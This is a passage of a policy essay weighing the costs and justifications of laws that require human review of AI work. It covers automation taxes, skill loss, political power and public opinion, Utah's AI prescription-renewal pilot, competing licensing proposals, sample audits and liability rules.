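Kleiner and Soltas's 12% is hard to apply to laws that require human review of AI because it compares one human worker with another. Without a licensing law, someone without a licence does the work for somewhat less, but without a review requirement, software may do it for almost nothing. Licensing raised pay by 15%, whereas in the worked example even a review that anyone competent may perform raises the price from $1 to $26. Kleiner and Soltas warn that their method may be unreliable for large changes. They also leave out doctors and lawyers, whose work many of the new AI laws concern.

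An unchanged review rule also costs more as AI gets cheaper, because it prevents more cases and each would have brought a larger benefit. The table combines cheaper AI with a falling error rate in the example market with 100 licensed reviewers. It assumes that the reviewers catch every error and that each error would have cost outsiders $5,000.

| AI's cost per case | AI's error rate | Daily cost of the rule | Daily harm prevented | Net benefit |
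|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 3% | $161,000 | $750,000 | $589,000 |
| $100 | 2% | $276,000 | $600,000 | $324,000 |
| $50 | 1% | $441,000 | $350,000 | −$91,000 |
| $1 | 0.25% | $651,210 | $99,750 | −$551,460 |

The rule is clearly worth keeping at first but clearly not by the last row, even though the reviewers make no mistakes. The error rates are invented, and review could be justified for much longer if a system's rare mistakes were catastrophic. If the harm from each error rose to $50,000, the rule would still be worth keeping in the last row.

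Most of the increase in cost comes from the shortage of reviewers. If anyone competent could become a reviewer, the daily cost would rise only from $118,750 to $193,250 as AI's cost fell from $150 to $1.

Cheaper AI raises the cost of the rule only up to a limit. With 100 reviewers, the rule would cost $656,000 a day even if AI were free, barely more than in the last row. Beyond that, the cost grows mainly if people find new uses for the work. If buyers wanted twice as many cases at every price, the rule would cost society about $2.1 million a day with the same 100 reviewers, more than three times as much.

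## The case for and against keeping human roles by law

A rule that costs more than the errors it prevents can still have serious defenders, because people want human roles protected for other reasons. They worry about lost wages and skills, about who will hold power, and about being judged by a machine. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults want their government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, two aims that can require quite different laws.

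### Lost income

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers in a Gallup survey worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Losing a long-held job can do lasting damage. Some six years after losing their jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s, experienced Pennsylvania workers still earned about a quarter less than they had before.

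If automation makes a country richer, the winners could compensate the losers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which a tax on workers who gain from AI can restore the wages of those it replaces and still leave the taxed workers better off. But governments often fail to compensate those who lose out. The main American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, because Congress had not renewed it.

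In what economists call a second-best problem, the ideal remedy is unavailable, so a measure that would otherwise be wasteful, such as a tax on robots, may do some good.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) argue that a robot tax can ease a problem with income tax. The tax office sees what people earn but not what they are capable of, so a machinist and an engineer with the same income pay the same tax. If support for low earners is generous, some engineers will work fewer hours to qualify for it. A robot tax narrows the gap between the two groups' wages before income tax applies, as long as robots replace machinists and make engineers more productive.

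Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, use the same mechanism but follow workers through their careers. In their model, people choose an occupation when young and cannot change it. A robot tax helps older people already in routine work, but a permanent one would attract young people into jobs that machines will soon take over. The best tax therefore falls to zero as the older workers retire. The government would find it hard to keep to that plan, because it would always be tempted to extend the tax for whoever was then in routine work. Rules that protect jobs tend to outlast their purpose for a similar reason.

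*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) justifies a tax on automation even for a government that does not care about inequality. Firms weigh the cost of a machine against its later profits, discounted at the market interest rate. But displaced workers who have no savings and cannot borrow need money now far more than that rate implies. Firms ignore this and automate too fast. A tax slows them down, which keeps wages up in the years when displaced workers are shortest of cash. If the government could get enough money to those workers directly, this reason for the tax would disappear.

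| Model | Best tax on automation | What the government cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value | Tax people by skill |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, then 2.2%, 0.6% and zero | Tax people by skill |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, then falling to zero by year 25 | Give displaced workers enough cash to get by |

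These taxes on automation are small, and so are their benefits. In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, the tax increases the time it takes to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. Measured as an equivalent change in consumption, welfare rises by 0.80% for displaced workers and falls by 0.19% for other current workers and 0.08% for later generations, for a net gain of 0.20%. Giving displaced workers the same benefit in cash would cost about $20,000 each, far more in total than the United States has budgeted for workers hurt by trade.

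The first row of the table comes from *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news article on the published work. An April 2022 draft by Costinot and Werning gave a rate of 3.78 to 6.42%, so the exact rate is quite uncertain. The draft also shows that the best tax can fall as machines get cheaper, even while inequality rises, partly because each additional robot may affect wages less once there are many.

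Other work supports similar conclusions about timing. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo calculate temporary taxes on automation and Chinese imports, and conclude that Colombia should have opened its markets more gradually in 1990. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones, which could happen soon.

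*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a much stronger case for intervention, based on a model in which laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose AI does $100 of work for $30, the laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The firm saves $70 and the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. By the paper's formulas, the ten firms would automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their joint profits. In the model, retraining reduces this excess but does not eliminate it, and a basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. A tax equal to the loss each firm causes the others would eliminate the excess.

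The $35 may not vanish from the economy, which weakens this argument. Whoever keeps the savings can spend them elsewhere. The basic model leaves this out by assuming that owners buy nothing from the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits in the industry, but a model of one industry is weak evidence that spending in the whole economy will fall.

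A required human step also slows automation, but it is a poor substitute for any of these taxes. In the worked market example, a 7% tax would raise the price from $1 to $1.07, while compulsory review by 100 licence holders would raise it to $240. The review rule brings in no money for displaced workers and has no end date. Its one practical advantage is that officials can easily check for a signature. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the objection that a tax on automation may be hard to define and administer. Deciding which software counts as AI would be harder than counting robots.

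The main objection is that the rule helps the wrong people. When AI took over file preparation in the example, the work of about 1,200 assistants disappeared and the 100 licensed reviewers gained $476,800 a day. If the review has no benefit, as assumed earlier, the state could replace it with a $60 levy on each case. The price would then be $61, and the levy would raise $406,800 a day, enough to replace 85% of the assistants' old pay. By preventing some trades, the levy would cost society $36,000 a day, compared with $651,210 for the rule. Buyers, including poor ones, would pay about a quarter of what they pay under the rule.

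Licensing can also keep displaced workers from getting new jobs. The free-market R Street Institute cites research in which looser licensing offset more than 90% of the harm that automation did to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That research concerned robots rather than AI, and places with looser licensing may differ in other ways, so licensing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, reserving more occupations seems unlikely to help someone who has just lost a job and holds no licence.

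### Lost skill

If AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, there may eventually be nobody able to check the machines.

The clearest evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres where doctors had begun to use AI that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A drop of six percentage points within months is large enough to worry about, although nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain part of it.

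The evidence on entry-level jobs is more mixed. Gan summarises a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of the work histories of about 65 million Americans. At firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, mostly because the firms hired fewer people. Senior employment did not change. But Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Once they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared.

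A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that 3.3% of senior people leave each year and that beginners take ten years to become senior. If the number of beginners halved today, the number of senior people would stay the same for a decade, then be about 14% lower 20 years from now and 24% lower 30 years from now. That delay gives governments time to respond, but by the time anyone noticed a shortage, the people who would have trained would be in other careers.

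Requiring a signature does little to preserve human skill. It protects the senior person's job while AI takes over the junior work that people learn from. To keep people skilled, a law would have to make them do some of the work themselves, for example by having doctors perform every tenth colonoscopy without AI.

Governments and employers can also pay for practice directly. Airlines train pilots in simulators for emergencies they may never face in the air, and the US government spends more than $15 billion a year on training new doctors in hospitals. In the worked example, 3.3 of the 100 reviewers need replacing each year. Giving each replacement three years of practice at $100,000 a year would cost about $1 million annually, which is less than the rule costs in two days.

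Firms won't necessarily pay for this training, since a trained employee can leave for a competitor, so there is a good case for public funding. It is less clear whether practice on old or simulated cases teaches as much as responsibility for real ones. Pilot training suggests that it can when the simulator is realistic, but a frightened client is hard to simulate for a trainee lawyer.

### Political power

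*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, quitting, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere. If AI supplies the labour, a government could lose much of its reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. This could happen through many separate decisions to replace workers with cheaper and better AI, without any AI rebelling.

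Oil states give some idea of the danger, since many governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in the state's dependence on its people, though citizens would be wise to build them beforehand.

People have sometimes stopped an abuse of power by refusing to take part, which machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would not do. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but special forces commanders refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days.

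A sign-off that is only a formality would not have helped in Moscow either. A clerk who has six seconds for each decision, and whose employer can replace them the same day, cannot realistically refuse. The commanders could, because they understood the order, controlled the troops and could refuse together. A law meant to preserve this kind of check would have to give people information, time and protection from dismissal. It would also need to apply where refusal matters most, such as in armed force, policing, the courts and elections administration.

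The power argument is therefore a weak defence of most human steps that the law now requires. Louisiana's licensing of florists, for example, does not protect anyone's liberty. If 100 licensed reviewers can stop 3,200 cases a day by striking, they have leverage, but they are more likely to use it to raise their own pay than to protect the public's freedom.

A legal requirement for human workers is also less secure than a real need for them. A king who needed soldiers could not abolish that need by decree, but a government that no longer needs human officials can repeal the law that reserves their jobs. Such a law can give citizens more time while they still have political power, but it can't replace that power once they have lost it.

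### Dignity and accountability

Some people think that certain decisions require a human being even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Criminal sentencing is the usual example. Sentencing involves predicting whether someone will reoffend, but it also expresses the community's condemnation. On this view, the defendant is entitled to address somebody who knows what losing years of freedom means and must give reasons and answer for them.

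American courts have partly accepted this idea. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not properly challenge the score because the company that produced it kept its formula secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

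Requiring a human judge may harm some defendants. Suppose judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants and software would wrongly jail 30. Keeping the judges then means 20 more people are wrongly jailed. Someone can consistently accept that result, but they should acknowledge it, and those 20 people might reasonably feel that the system had not respected their dignity.

One way to reduce the conflict is to give defendants a right to a human judge that they may waive. Americans accused of serious crimes, for instance, have a right to a jury but can usually choose trial by a judge alone if the prosecution and the court agree. A waivable right protects defendants who want a human judge without imposing one on everyone else. It would not satisfy people who think the public is also owed a human decision, or who fear that officials would press poor defendants to take the quicker option.

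Accountability is a separate argument for keeping human roles by law. A judge who can reject the software's recommendation and must explain the sentence is accountable in a useful sense. The argument fails where the person is only a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

### Which jobs people want to keep human

In the most detailed survey on this subject, Simon Friis and James Riley (2025) asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample from 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*).

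The public supported automating 30% of the occupations studied with current AI and 58% with a better, cheaper version. In 12% of occupations, people considered automation morally wrong however good the AI was, according to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The remaining 30% or so had neither majority support nor a firm moral objection.

| Occupation | Moral repugnance of using AI (1 to 7) |
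|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.9 |
| People who look after children | 5.9 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Transport planners | 2.4 |
| Filing clerks | 2.2 |

These results give some support to the argument about sentencing, since people objected to automated hearing officers almost as strongly as to automated therapists. They give much less support to protecting jobs in general. The occupations where people resist AI also tend to pay more and employ more white and female workers, so laws that followed public opinion could widen income and racial disparities.

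People are more cautious in surveys about particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Only 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. The online sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

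In health care, most people accept AI if a person checks its work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 52% would accept AI translation for patients if a human did a final review, and another 26% would accept it with no review. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would let AI act alone and 46% want it to have no part. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to suppose that AI read medical scans more accurately than humans, 81% still wanted both to read them, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI.

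That 81% doesn't show how many people would want a second opinion if they had to pay or wait for it, because the question mentioned neither a price nor a delay. Most people would accept a free second opinion on almost anything. New Jersey drivers likewise say they prefer an attendant to pump their petrol, although full service has nearly vanished in states where drivers can choose. Respondents may also have assumed that adding a human makes the result more accurate, which is often false once the AI is more accurate than the human.

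Attitudes to AI in health care differ widely by income. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. Similarly, 55% of the upper-income group thought AI would lead to better health for patients, compared with 25% of the lower-income group. People on low incomes may expect to be treated by AI while richer patients still see doctors. Their doubts deserve attention because they might gain most from cheaper care.

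These attitudes may not fade as younger generations replace older ones. The share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while people over 65 became more optimistic. A King's College London survey also found more opposition to clinical AI among people aged 18 to 24 (49%) than among those over 65 (36%).

### Paying for a person by choice

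If people value human work, many of them will pay for it without a law. In the King's College survey, 78% would trust a doctor more than AI for psychological therapy and 5% would trust AI more. Human therapists should therefore keep plenty of clients even if AI therapy is legal and cheap. But clients need to know what they are buying, and it is increasingly hard to tell online whether a person wrote a message or painted a picture.

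In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) propose a system for proving that a person did the work. They expect buyers to pay extra for human work when they want a relationship, as in therapy; a human origin, as in handmade pottery; or someone to hold responsible, as with a lawyer. They cite studies in which people valued objects more when these were labelled as human-made, even if the objects looked identical.

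Existing digital labels can record how a file changed and whether AI was used, but not what a person contributed. A label on a legal letter would be more useful if it stated that AI wrote the draft and that a named solicitor read it and accepts liability. McGurk and Khachaturov want labels to distinguish between authors, reviewers and people who take responsibility. Workers should be able to move their record between platforms and prove what they contributed without constant monitoring. Any system that scores how "human" someone's work is should be audited, because the scores could affect pay.

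This would work much like certification, and its weakness is fraud. The same paper cites an auction experiment in which even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay for art. An artist who used AI for one small step would have a strong reason to hide it, and this would be hard to check without the monitoring the proposal rules out.

McGurk and Khachaturov admit that the premium for human work may support few jobs and go mostly to workers who serve the rich. Care workers, often low-paid women or migrants, may be least able to afford certification. Defendants also cannot pay extra for a human judge, nor can benefit claimants pay extra for a human official. Labels can replace a legal requirement that therapists and portrait painters be human, but only the law can guarantee that a person makes the decision when the state is the one deciding.

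### Bastiat's candlemakers

In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat published the best-known attack on protecting work for its own sake. His satirical petition, supposedly from France's candlemakers, complains that the sun is a foreign rival flooding the country with light at an impossibly low price. The candlemakers ask for a law to close all windows, shutters and skylights during the day, and promise that it will create work for everyone who supplies them, from sheep farmers to whalers.

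Legally required work can create real jobs and still make a country poorer, as in the worked example. With free entry, the review requirement employs about 234 reviewers at $800 a day each, or about $187,000 a day in total. The example assumes the review has no benefit, so buyers would be better off paying the reviewers the same money to stay at home. Buyers would avoid the $6,250 a day in lost trades, and the reviewers could spend the day on something useful.

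Bastiat's parody is much less effective against the other arguments. Sunlight doesn't raise the concerns that AI does about errors or about the possibility that it might one day take over the government. In therapy or a criminal trial, the presence of a person may also be part of what people want, whereas people don't buy candles for contact with the candlemaker. The models of gradual change add something here too, because the petition leaves out the hardship of the candlemakers themselves.

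### Unequal access and competition from elsewhere

Reserving work for professionals does the most harm to people who can't afford to hire one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Without an AI lawyer, a tenant facing eviction would often have no lawyer at all. Banning imperfect help because a professional would do better protects only people who could have hired the professional.

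The best reply to proposals to lift the ban on AI doing this work is that doing so could produce a two-tier system in which only the rich can afford a human professional and everyone poorer has to use software. There is also a real political risk that a government will cut the budget for legal aid or public clinics once a cheap substitute exists. But many poor people already get no legal help, so legal software that works would be an improvement for them. In medicine, whether patients would be better off depends on the task, since someone the AI wrongly reassures may be worse off than someone who waits a week for a doctor.

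Competition from places without the rule can also weaken it. A required step that adds $239 to a $1 case gives every buyer a reason to send the case elsewhere. Buyers can send contract drafting, bookkeeping and scan reading abroad in seconds, though not haircuts, court hearings or petrol sales. A law covering work that can be done abroad may therefore push jobs out of the country instead of protecting them, unless it applies to everyone who sells to local customers, as the EU's data-protection rules do.

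The same pressure is more dangerous for rules meant to preserve political control. A country that requires human approval for each use of force may lose to one that does not, because machines react faster. Kulveit and colleagues count such competition among the main reasons people could lose influence. If they are right, the best-justified human roles are also among the hardest for one country to keep alone, and keeping them would require agreements between rivals.

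Competition destroys good and bad rules alike, so pressure on a requirement doesn't show whether it has merit. Business founders in Italy rushed to skip the notary when they could, and people laundering money would do the same.

### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could measure: how far displaced workers' pay falls and whether help reaches them, whether doctors who rely on AI become worse at working without it, and whether tenants with an AI lawyer keep their homes more often than tenants with no lawyer. The argument that reserving work for people preserves their skills depends almost entirely on such facts. Someone who believes it should change their mind if funded practice turns out to keep people competent.

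The argument from income depends on both facts and value judgments. Economists can estimate how much a rule costs buyers and how much licence holders gain, but not how much a dollar lost by a 55-year-old paralegal should count against a dollar saved by her clients. Models of automation taxes have to assume an answer. Beraja and Zorzi choose weights that remove any preference for equality, and a government that cared more about displaced workers would slow automation further.

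The argument about political power is hard to settle because nobody can run an experiment to test whether governments would neglect citizens they no longer needed, and the answer may come too late to be useful. People therefore have to decide how much growth to give up to guard against a danger of unknown size. Two people who agree on all the available evidence could reasonably disagree about how much that should be.

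The argument from dignity rests mostly on values, though some of its claims can be tested, such as whether defendants feel that a human judge has listened to them. Better evidence will not settle the rest. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans who oppose AI would not change their view even if it proved safe and beneficial. Friis and Riley found that support for automation nearly doubled when people imagined better AI. Both findings can be true, because Friis and Riley surveyed the whole public and the other result covers only opponents. As the technology improved, most people would probably object less to automating most jobs, while a smaller group would continue to object. For a few roles, such as priest, nanny or judge, a large part of the public would probably also continue to object.

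## Ways to keep the protection without the bottleneck

Most required human steps exist to prevent errors or to hold someone responsible for them. Other rules can do both with much less human time, although they don't satisfy people who think a person should make certain decisions whatever the error rate. These rules also need things that a signature does not, such as reliable data and a company that can pay for the harm it causes.

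### Utah's prescription renewals

A state can authorise an AI system directly, much as it authorises a nurse practitioner. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the state's programme, announced in January, as the first in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. The system, made by the company Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew a licensed clinician's prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug, and the company chose to leave out injections.

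According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug, choose a pharmacy in the state, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4. The AI then gathers medical information, checks for interactions with other drugs, and either recommends the renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

Utah allowed AI-driven prescription renewals without rewriting its medical law. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. Such agreements last one to three years.

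Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions in Utah has to pass through three phases. In the first, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal; the original plan required this for the first 250 patients. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks cases at random. Seven months after launch, the programme was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

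Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate for 97% of these recommendations, a generous measure because it counts a renewal as correct even if the other doctor would have held it back. Neither doctor would have approved the other 3% on the information the AI had gathered, though asking for more information doesn't mean they had found a danger.

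The AI referred the other 28% of requests to doctors, and 31% of these referrals were considered overly cautious by doctors who reviewed them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time but might also let through more bad renewals. The doctors who judged these cases were Doctronic's own, but the state has started an independent review.

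Even a cautious system could relieve much of the bottleneck. If the AI still referred 28% of requests to doctors in the second phase, and they checked a tenth of the rest, doctors would handle about 35 of every 100. The same doctors could then deal with nearly three times as many patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

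Doctors objected to the programme. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for its immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system went live. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Doctors have a financial interest, because some renewals involve a paid visit. But the complaint about secrecy is fair, because a board can't assess a safety plan it hasn't seen. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

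### Licensing a company or authorising a function

Utah's contract covers one company for a limited time. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would make permission more general, but they differ on what to license. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a post on a doctor's blog called Nonalgorithmic, compares them.

Version 2.1 of the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures, would license a company as a health care provider. At the highest level, the company's AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person looking at each case. The Cicero Institute posted the bill in September. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, but neither state passed one.

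A new company would hold a provisional licence for two years. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would get the provisional licence automatically by swearing that it met the requirements. A deadline is useful because a regulator who never decides has in effect refused, but an understaffed agency might let in systems it had not examined. Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) limits this risk by ending the automatic licence after 90 days or when the agency decides, whichever comes first.

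The second comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which published its framework on 13 October. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework covers which tasks an AI tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. By "licensure" for AI, the AMA means only permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity. It opposes letting AI hold a doctor's licence, as it states in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

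| | Cicero Institute's model act | AMA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets permission | A company, as a health care provider | An AI system, for a defined clinical function |
| Evidence | Two provisional years, then results at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's | Evidence for the function, then continued good performance |
| Who answers for harm | The company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period | Developers, health systems and doctors, each for what they control |

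The third row comes partly from a separate AMA paper on liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who pays a claim. Dividing responsibility by control is fairer to doctors, but it leaves an injured patient to work out which of three parties failed. The Cicero act gives the patient one company to sue, though it shields the doctor the company names as medical director from automatic liability for the AI's output.

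Authorising AI for one function at a time is the safer starting point, because evidence about renewing blood-pressure tablets reveals little about diagnosing chest pain. But the AMA is a private association whose members gain if doctors stay in charge, and its framework binds nobody until a legislature or hospital adopts it. A regulator who applied the framework's principle without setting a deadline could ask for more evidence indefinitely.

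AI companies can seek economic rents too. The Cicero act says oversight must not protect the economic interests of traditional health professions, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the act's damages cap, voting rule and insurance mandates serve the economic interests of AI companies. The cap applies to non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than for bills and lost pay. If a system causes one serious injury in 50,000 cases, with $1 million of pain and suffering, the expected harm is $20 a case. With a cap of $250,000, the company pays $5 of that and patients bear the other $15. This gives the company an advantage over human doctors wherever the doctors face a higher cap or none.

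The voting rule would constrain the regulator, because any new rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do would need the votes of two-thirds of an advisory board. In version 2.0 the board has nine members: four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology and AI. Six votes are needed, so the four experts could block a restriction that everyone else supported. Version 2.0 also requires written findings that the restriction addresses a patient-safety risk and is the least restrictive way to do so. That requirement would be sensible for any licensing board, but the veto would constrain the regulator much more.

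Version 2.0 also has a gap in its audit rules. Companies must keep a copy of each version of their system for two years so that an auditor can replay a decision, but this requirement does not cover parts built on another firm's closed model, such as a general-purpose language model. At many companies, those could be the parts that made the decision.

The bill may spread despite its failures in Idaho and Iowa. ALEC, which drafts model laws with state legislators, has posted its *Clinical AI Services Act* for members to debate. *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents nurses, reports that nurses and physicians fear the act would weaken patient protections. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* mentions a proposal to move the decision to the federal level by creating a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Companies would not have to apply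 separately in every state, but a mistake by the office would affect the whole country.

Permission can be narrower still. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades each pairing of a task and an action on five levels, from giving information to managing treatment autonomously. One boundary separates actions that a person authorises case by case, as in Utah's first phase, from actions the AI takes within set limits, as in the later phases. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the system may do and under what conditions, and it would lose some of its authority if those conditions were no longer met. A clinic might let AI renew a blood-pressure drug by itself but only prepare the renewal of an antidepressant. Liu and Liu acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the scheme is workable or that different assessors would assign the same levels.

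### Checking a sample

Once a system is allowed to act alone, somebody has to notice if it gets worse. Checking a random sample does this with a small fraction of the work of checking everything. If a share *e* of cases is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 95% gives the sample sizes below, and the rule of thumb that the sample needed is about 3 divided by the error rate.

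| True error rate | Cases needed if auditors spot every error | Cases needed if they spot 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The number of cases reviewers must check to detect a given error rate hardly depends on how many the system handles, so a law should set a number instead of a percentage. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, Utah's 10% sample would take three months to reach the 299 cases needed to detect a 1% error rate. At 100,000 renewals a month, reviewers would check 10,000 a month, far more than needed. The planned first phase, at 250 renewals, was also too small. Even if none of them contained a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

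An auditor needs to check more cases to show that errors have become more common than to find a single error. Telling a 1% error rate from an acceptable 0.5% takes about 2,500 cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the change. In the worked market example, checking that many every month at $25 each would cost $62,500 a month and occupy about four full-time reviewers. Spread over all cases, the audit would add roughly 26 cents per case, compared with $25 per case for reviewing every one.

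An average error rate can hide a problem in one group. Detecting a 1% error rate separately for each of 192 drugs would take more than 57,000 checks, so auditors would have to concentrate on the dangerous drugs. The company must not choose the sample or know in advance which cases are in it. Auditors also find most mistakes after the harm has happened, and they don't correct mistakes outside the sample. Auditing therefore suits errors that are individually tolerable, like an unnecessary prescription renewal, much better than a single failure that could kill many people.

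### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to keep human review for exactly as long as the review saves more than it costs. At an error rate of 1% and $5,000 an error, the company expects to pay $50 a case, so it would buy a $25 review that caught more than half the errors. Once the error rate falls below the break-even of 0.5%, the company drops the review without any change in the law.

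Insurance has to be compulsory because a small company could otherwise go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing. This is more likely with software than with human work, because one flaw can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices. Britain took this approach to self-driving vehicles in a 2018 law. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

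Liability works poorly when victims can't tell that they were harmed or who did it. If only one in four victims makes a claim, the company pays $12.50 of the $50 and gives up review too soon. A new system also has no claims record for insurers to use. A damages cap weakens the incentive further, which is another reason to be wary of the one in the Cicero act. In medicine, many patients also get worse even with perfect care, so a court would still have to decide whether the AI's output was wrong.

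Lovén suggests making holders of a special credential strictly liable for the AI work they sign. That could suit a lawyer who picks the software and sets the pace of work, but an employee with a few seconds per case would become a "moral crumple zone" by law, liable for errors they had little chance to catch.

### Certification and the right to ask for a person

A state can also replace a licence with certification, which protects only a title. In Britain anyone may prepare accounts for a fee, but only members of particular bodies may call themselves chartered accountants, and only registered auditors may sign a statutory audit. Customers who want a qualified person can still find one, and the state still requires one for the audit, the task outsiders rely on most. In the market from the worked example, buyers who valued a person's review at more than $25 would still buy it.

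Certification fails if customers ignore the title, as home-improvement customers seem to do, or if the harm falls on someone else. Lovén proposes certifying particular AI-assisted workflows instead of whole practitioners. Similarly, pilots already need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft on top of their basic certificate. A short qualification in reviewing one kind of file could also ease the shortage of reviewers where the law still requires review.

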